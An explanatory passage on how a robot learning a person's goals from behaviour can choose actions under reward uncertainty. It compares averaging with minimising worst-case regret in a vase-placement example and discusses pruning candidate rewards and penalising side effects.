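In the first café example, the probability that the near café is worth 1 was under 0.1% under the noisy-rational model and 50% under the short-sighted model. If both models are equally plausible, the combined probability is about 25%. The far café is then the safer choice for a machine choosing on this person's behalf, because it is worth 4 under both goals, while the near one might be worth only 1.

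The feasible reward set that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2026 fits this approach well. At the docks, with a declared regret bound of 0.1, sailing to A loses at most 0.11 under any reward function in the set, while sailing to B could lose 1.

Sometimes no action is good under every candidate. Suppose a robot has to place a vase and has three candidate goals: the centre of the table (50%), anywhere on the table (30%) and above the cup (20%). The cup now stands near the edge. A correct placement is worth 1, and asking first costs 0.3 in lost time and annoyance:

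| Action | Centre | Anywhere | Above the cup | Average value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the centre | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Put it above the cup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A robot that maximises the average value puts the vase in the centre, while one that minimises the largest regret asks first. Maximising the average makes sense when mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, as they are with a vase. Minimising the largest regret makes more sense when a mistake would be permanent or when the learner's probabilities may be unreliable.

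This kind of caution is useful only if the list of candidates is reasonably short. If a learner kept every reward function that some planner could reconcile with the behaviour, no action would be acceptable under all of them. The learner can drop candidates whose combined probability is below a threshold, such as 1%, and set a lower threshold when a mistake would do more harm. The rewards also need a common scale, or a candidate with large values will determine every comparison.

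The true goal may still be missing from the list of candidates. Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, and using planning methods that allow for the reward function being wrong, such as those that penalise side effects. A robot with such a penalty would leave the other objects on the table where they are, in case the person cares about something that none of its candidate goals includes.
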